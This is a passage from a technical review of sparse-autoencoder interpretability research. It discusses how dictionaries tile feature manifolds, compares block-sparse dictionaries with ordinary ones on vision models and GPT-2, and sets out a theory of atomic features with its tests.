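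The full method, applied to a BatchTopK dictionary with 32,768 latents, recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody was looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

Bhalla and colleagues call this recovery "possible but unreliable", because latents that respond to several things at once blur the pattern of which latents fire together. The couplings form clear groups under capture and shattering but not under dilution, so the method should work worst under dilution, which is where they place today's dictionaries. Strong negative couplings can also arise without a manifold. Latents for French and Korean text, for example, exclude each other without lying on a common curve, and only the final check on the main directions could rule out such a group.

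### Making the subspace the unit

If groups of latents are what matter, a dictionary could learn the groups directly. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do this with block-sparse featurizers for vision models. The dictionary consists of $G$ blocks. Block $g$ has $b$ decoder directions, the columns of $D_g$, and $b$ coordinates $z_g$. The objective is

$$\min_z\; \tfrac12 \Big\|x - \sum_g D_g z_g\Big\|^2 + \lambda \,\big|\{g : z_g \neq 0\}\big|$$

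so the penalty counts active blocks and ignores how many coordinates a block uses. Coordinates may be negative. Two of their three versions enforce sparsity by keeping the $k$ blocks with the largest norm $\|z_g\|$, and the third penalises the norms.

An ordinary L0 penalty counts two active latents for the basis solution on a circle and one for a tile, which is why tiling can lower the loss. In a dictionary of blocks, a single two-dimensional block reconstructs every point of the circle exactly and incurs the penalty λ once. A second block on the same circle doesn't lower the loss further. In the allocation model, $L(n)$ drops to its floor at $n = 1$ and stays there, as it does for a discrete feature, so a dictionary of $N$ blocks finds $N$ features and accumulation can't occur.

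The argument requires the manifold to fit inside $b$ dimensions. A curve that ripples through a hundred dimensions would still need many blocks.

The individual neurons and ordinary latents that detect curves in Inception-v1, an image classifier, each respond to a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues trained a featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks, and one block responded to curves of all orientations. As a curve rotates once, the block's output traces a loop that winds once in one plane, twice in another and three times in a third. These planes carry 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. Although orientation is a single angle, a block would need at least six dimensions to capture this 89 per cent of the variance.

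### Block dictionaries against ordinary ones

On synthetic data, blocks do much better than single latents. Fel and colleagues used 128 features in a 128-dimensional space, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes, with four active on each input. For each feature, they measured how much of its contribution the best-matching block reconstructs by itself. The three block designs scored between 0.93 and 0.97. A TopK dictionary scored about 0.53, even though it was allowed as many latents for each feature as the feature's subspace has dimensions. The data match the assumptions behind the block objective, so this result mainly confirms that training finds the intended solution.

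For DINOv3, a vision model whose true features are unknown, the paper counts the bits needed to transmit an activation with 20 per cent of its variance lost, an error that image classification tolerates. The total covers which blocks are active, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary itself. Identifying the active units takes the most bits. By the paper's formula, identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits, while identifying 48 active latents out of 24,576 takes about 497, with the same number of directions and active coordinates in both cases. But the formula assumes that every combination is equally likely, so it overestimates the bits needed for an ordinary dictionary whose latents fire in predictable groups.

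Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every number of blocks and every sparsity tested. The best block size was two to four when the directions inside each block were perpendicular, and one to three when they were unconstrained. A block size of one is an ordinary dictionary. Even when blocks had 16 dimensions, their activity filled only about three on average.

These curves compare dictionaries with equal numbers of units, so the ordinary dictionary has a third as many directions and active coordinates as one with blocks of size three. The bit count accounts for this difference, but a comparison at matched size would be more convincing. Fel and colleagues also suspect that blocks would work poorly for language, because its features may be hierarchical or change over time.

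Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried language anyway and did match the size. They begin with a lower bound on tiling. Suppose a feature fills an open patch of directions in a $d$-dimensional subspace, and at most $k < d$ latents may be active on it. To reconstruct every point of length $t$ to within an error $\varepsilon$, a dictionary needs at least

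$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. Turned around, the squared error can fall no faster than $N^{-2k/(d-k)}$. With one active latent the exponent is at most $2/(d-1)$, which agrees with the geometric estimate of β. For a seven-dimensional subspace this gives 1/3, but two active latents raise the limit to 0.8. If α is 0.5, one additional active latent per manifold could be enough to leave the accumulation regime.

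In the synthetic test, tiling appeared when the number of active latents was reduced. With 64 active latents, a TopK dictionary used about 32 latents for a 16-dimensional feature, or two per dimension, as in a basis solution. With 32 active latents, it used about 647. A four-dimensional feature took about eight latents in both cases.

Their own dictionary keeps the $s$ blocks with the largest norm and minimises

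$$\frac1n \sum_i \|h_i - D\,a(h_i)\|^2 + \lambda_{\dim} \sum_k \|D_k E_k\|_*$$

Here $h_i$ is an activation vector, $a(h_i)$ its block code, and $E_k$ and $D_k$ are the encoder and decoder of block $k$. The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so penalizing it discourages a block from using more dimensions than it needs. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that every optimal solution puts the whole feature in one block if the data are a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, one block is active at a time, and $\lambda_{\dim}$ is not too large. If two blocks shared the feature, each would need all the sphere's dimensions, so the penalty would count those dimensions twice. Their proof does not cover several features at once.

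On GPT-2 small, they compared a dictionary of 4,096 six-direction blocks, with 20 blocks active, to three kinds of ordinary dictionary with the same total of 24,576 directions and about 120 active latents. The table gives the best result from the ordinary dictionaries on each measure.

| | Best ordinary dictionary | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's predictive performance kept | 99.7% | 98.7% |
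| Full absorption of first-letter features (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean absorption of concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Blocks reconstruct less accurately and reduce predictive performance about four times as much (1.3 against 0.3 per cent). Their automatic explanations are also worse, perhaps because one description has to cover several related values.

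The fourth row comes closest to measuring whether a unit holds a whole manifold. Dalili and Mahdavi chose the block, or up to six latents, that best detected a family such as weekdays, then tried to predict from its coordinates which member was present. This test may underrate tiles. A latent that fires only on Tuesdays detects a seventh of all weekdays, so its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) as a weekday detector is only 0.25. If the selection scores latents one at a time, it would pass over seven such latents, even though together they identify the day perfectly.

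Blocks also allow steering by concept. In Mistral 7B, when prompts called for a month name, removing the part of the activation in the months block lowered the probability of a month name from 86 to 41 per cent. In other prompts, adding a vector from that block raised the probability from 6 to 79 per cent. Adding vectors from the weekday block or random vectors of the same length left it at 8 per cent or less.

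### The missing scaling curve

If tiling flattens the loss curves of ordinary dictionaries, replacing latents with blocks should make the curves steeper. In the accumulation regime, the loss of an ordinary dictionary falls with exponent β, while that of a block dictionary with large enough blocks should fall with the larger exponent α. In the discovery regime, both losses fall with exponent α, and blocks only shift the curve. Comparing the two slopes would test the tiling explanation directly.

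Neither paper reports such a comparison. Fel and colleagues plot variance explained at four sizes, from 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, and it rises with size, but they don't fit a slope. They report that the advantage of blocks over single directions shrinks as dictionaries get wider, and suggest that a wide dictionary can cover a feature with several small blocks. Under accumulation the ratio of the two errors should grow with width, so the shrinking gap looks like evidence for the harmless case. The evidence is weak, because the difference between two falling errors can shrink while their ratio grows. Dalili and Mahdavi also varied the number of directions, but their main text reports family absorption, which is lower for blocks at both 24,576 and 49,152 directions, and not a loss curve.

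A proper test would compare both kinds of dictionary on the same layer, with the same number of active coordinates, at several widths, and fit a floor for each. It would need more than one block size, since blocks that are too small for a manifold also tile it.

### Size and active latents together

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, judge a dictionary by its size and its number of active latents together, without a loss curve. They assume that activations are exact sums of $M$ "atomic" features with non-negative strengths, at most $K$ of them present at once. They also require that any $2K$ of the feature directions are linearly independent, by a fixed margin. A rival dictionary that reconstructs everything exactly, with $m$ latents and at most $k$ active, counts as efficient if it meets one of these conditions:

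- it has the same size and the same limit on active latents ($m = M$ and $k = K$)
- it has fewer active latents ($k < K$)
- it is smaller and uses less than twice as many active latents ($m < M$ and $k < 2K$)

By the theorem, if the features vary richly enough, every efficient dictionary is the atomic one, up to the order of its latents. So an exact dictionary of any size needs at least $K$ active latents, and one with even one latent too few needs at least $2K$ on some inputs.

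A tiled manifold falls outside this result in three ways. First, it violates rich variation, which requires every set of $K$ features to occur together sometimes, with strengths that are not confined to a few lower-dimensional subspaces. Tiles on opposite sides of a circle never fire together. (Mutually exclusive discrete features, such as the seven weekdays if they are separate states, break this condition too.) Second, it violates the independence requirement, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. This requirement also rules out the four-latent basis solution. Third, the theorem concerns exact reconstruction, whereas a tiling is always approximate.

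Without the theorem, dictionary size and the number of active latents do not pick out a single best dictionary. On the circle, the basis solution has four latents with two active. The tiling has 24 with one active and an average error of 0.6 per cent, so it is sparser but larger. Rotating all 24 tiles by five degrees changes neither the size nor the number of active latents, so fixing both still does not determine the latents. For atoms, the theorem guarantees that the latents are determined.

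Peng and colleagues also predict that, under their assumptions, a larger dictionary should recover the same common features as a smaller one and add rarer ones, as in the discrete case of the allocation model. To test this, they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. Between dictionaries trained on different kinds of text, 26 to 59 per cent of features matched. Some broad features that split up at medium widths reappeared at the largest widths.

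This persistence is expected in the discovery regime, but how strongly it counts against tiling depends on how one matches latents. In a finer tiling, a new tile usually points in almost the same direction as each old one, so matching by direction would succeed even under tiling. Matching by firing pattern is stricter, because the new tile fires on only part of the old one's inputs. The return of broad features is harder to explain by tiling, since adding latents to a manifold makes its tiles narrower.
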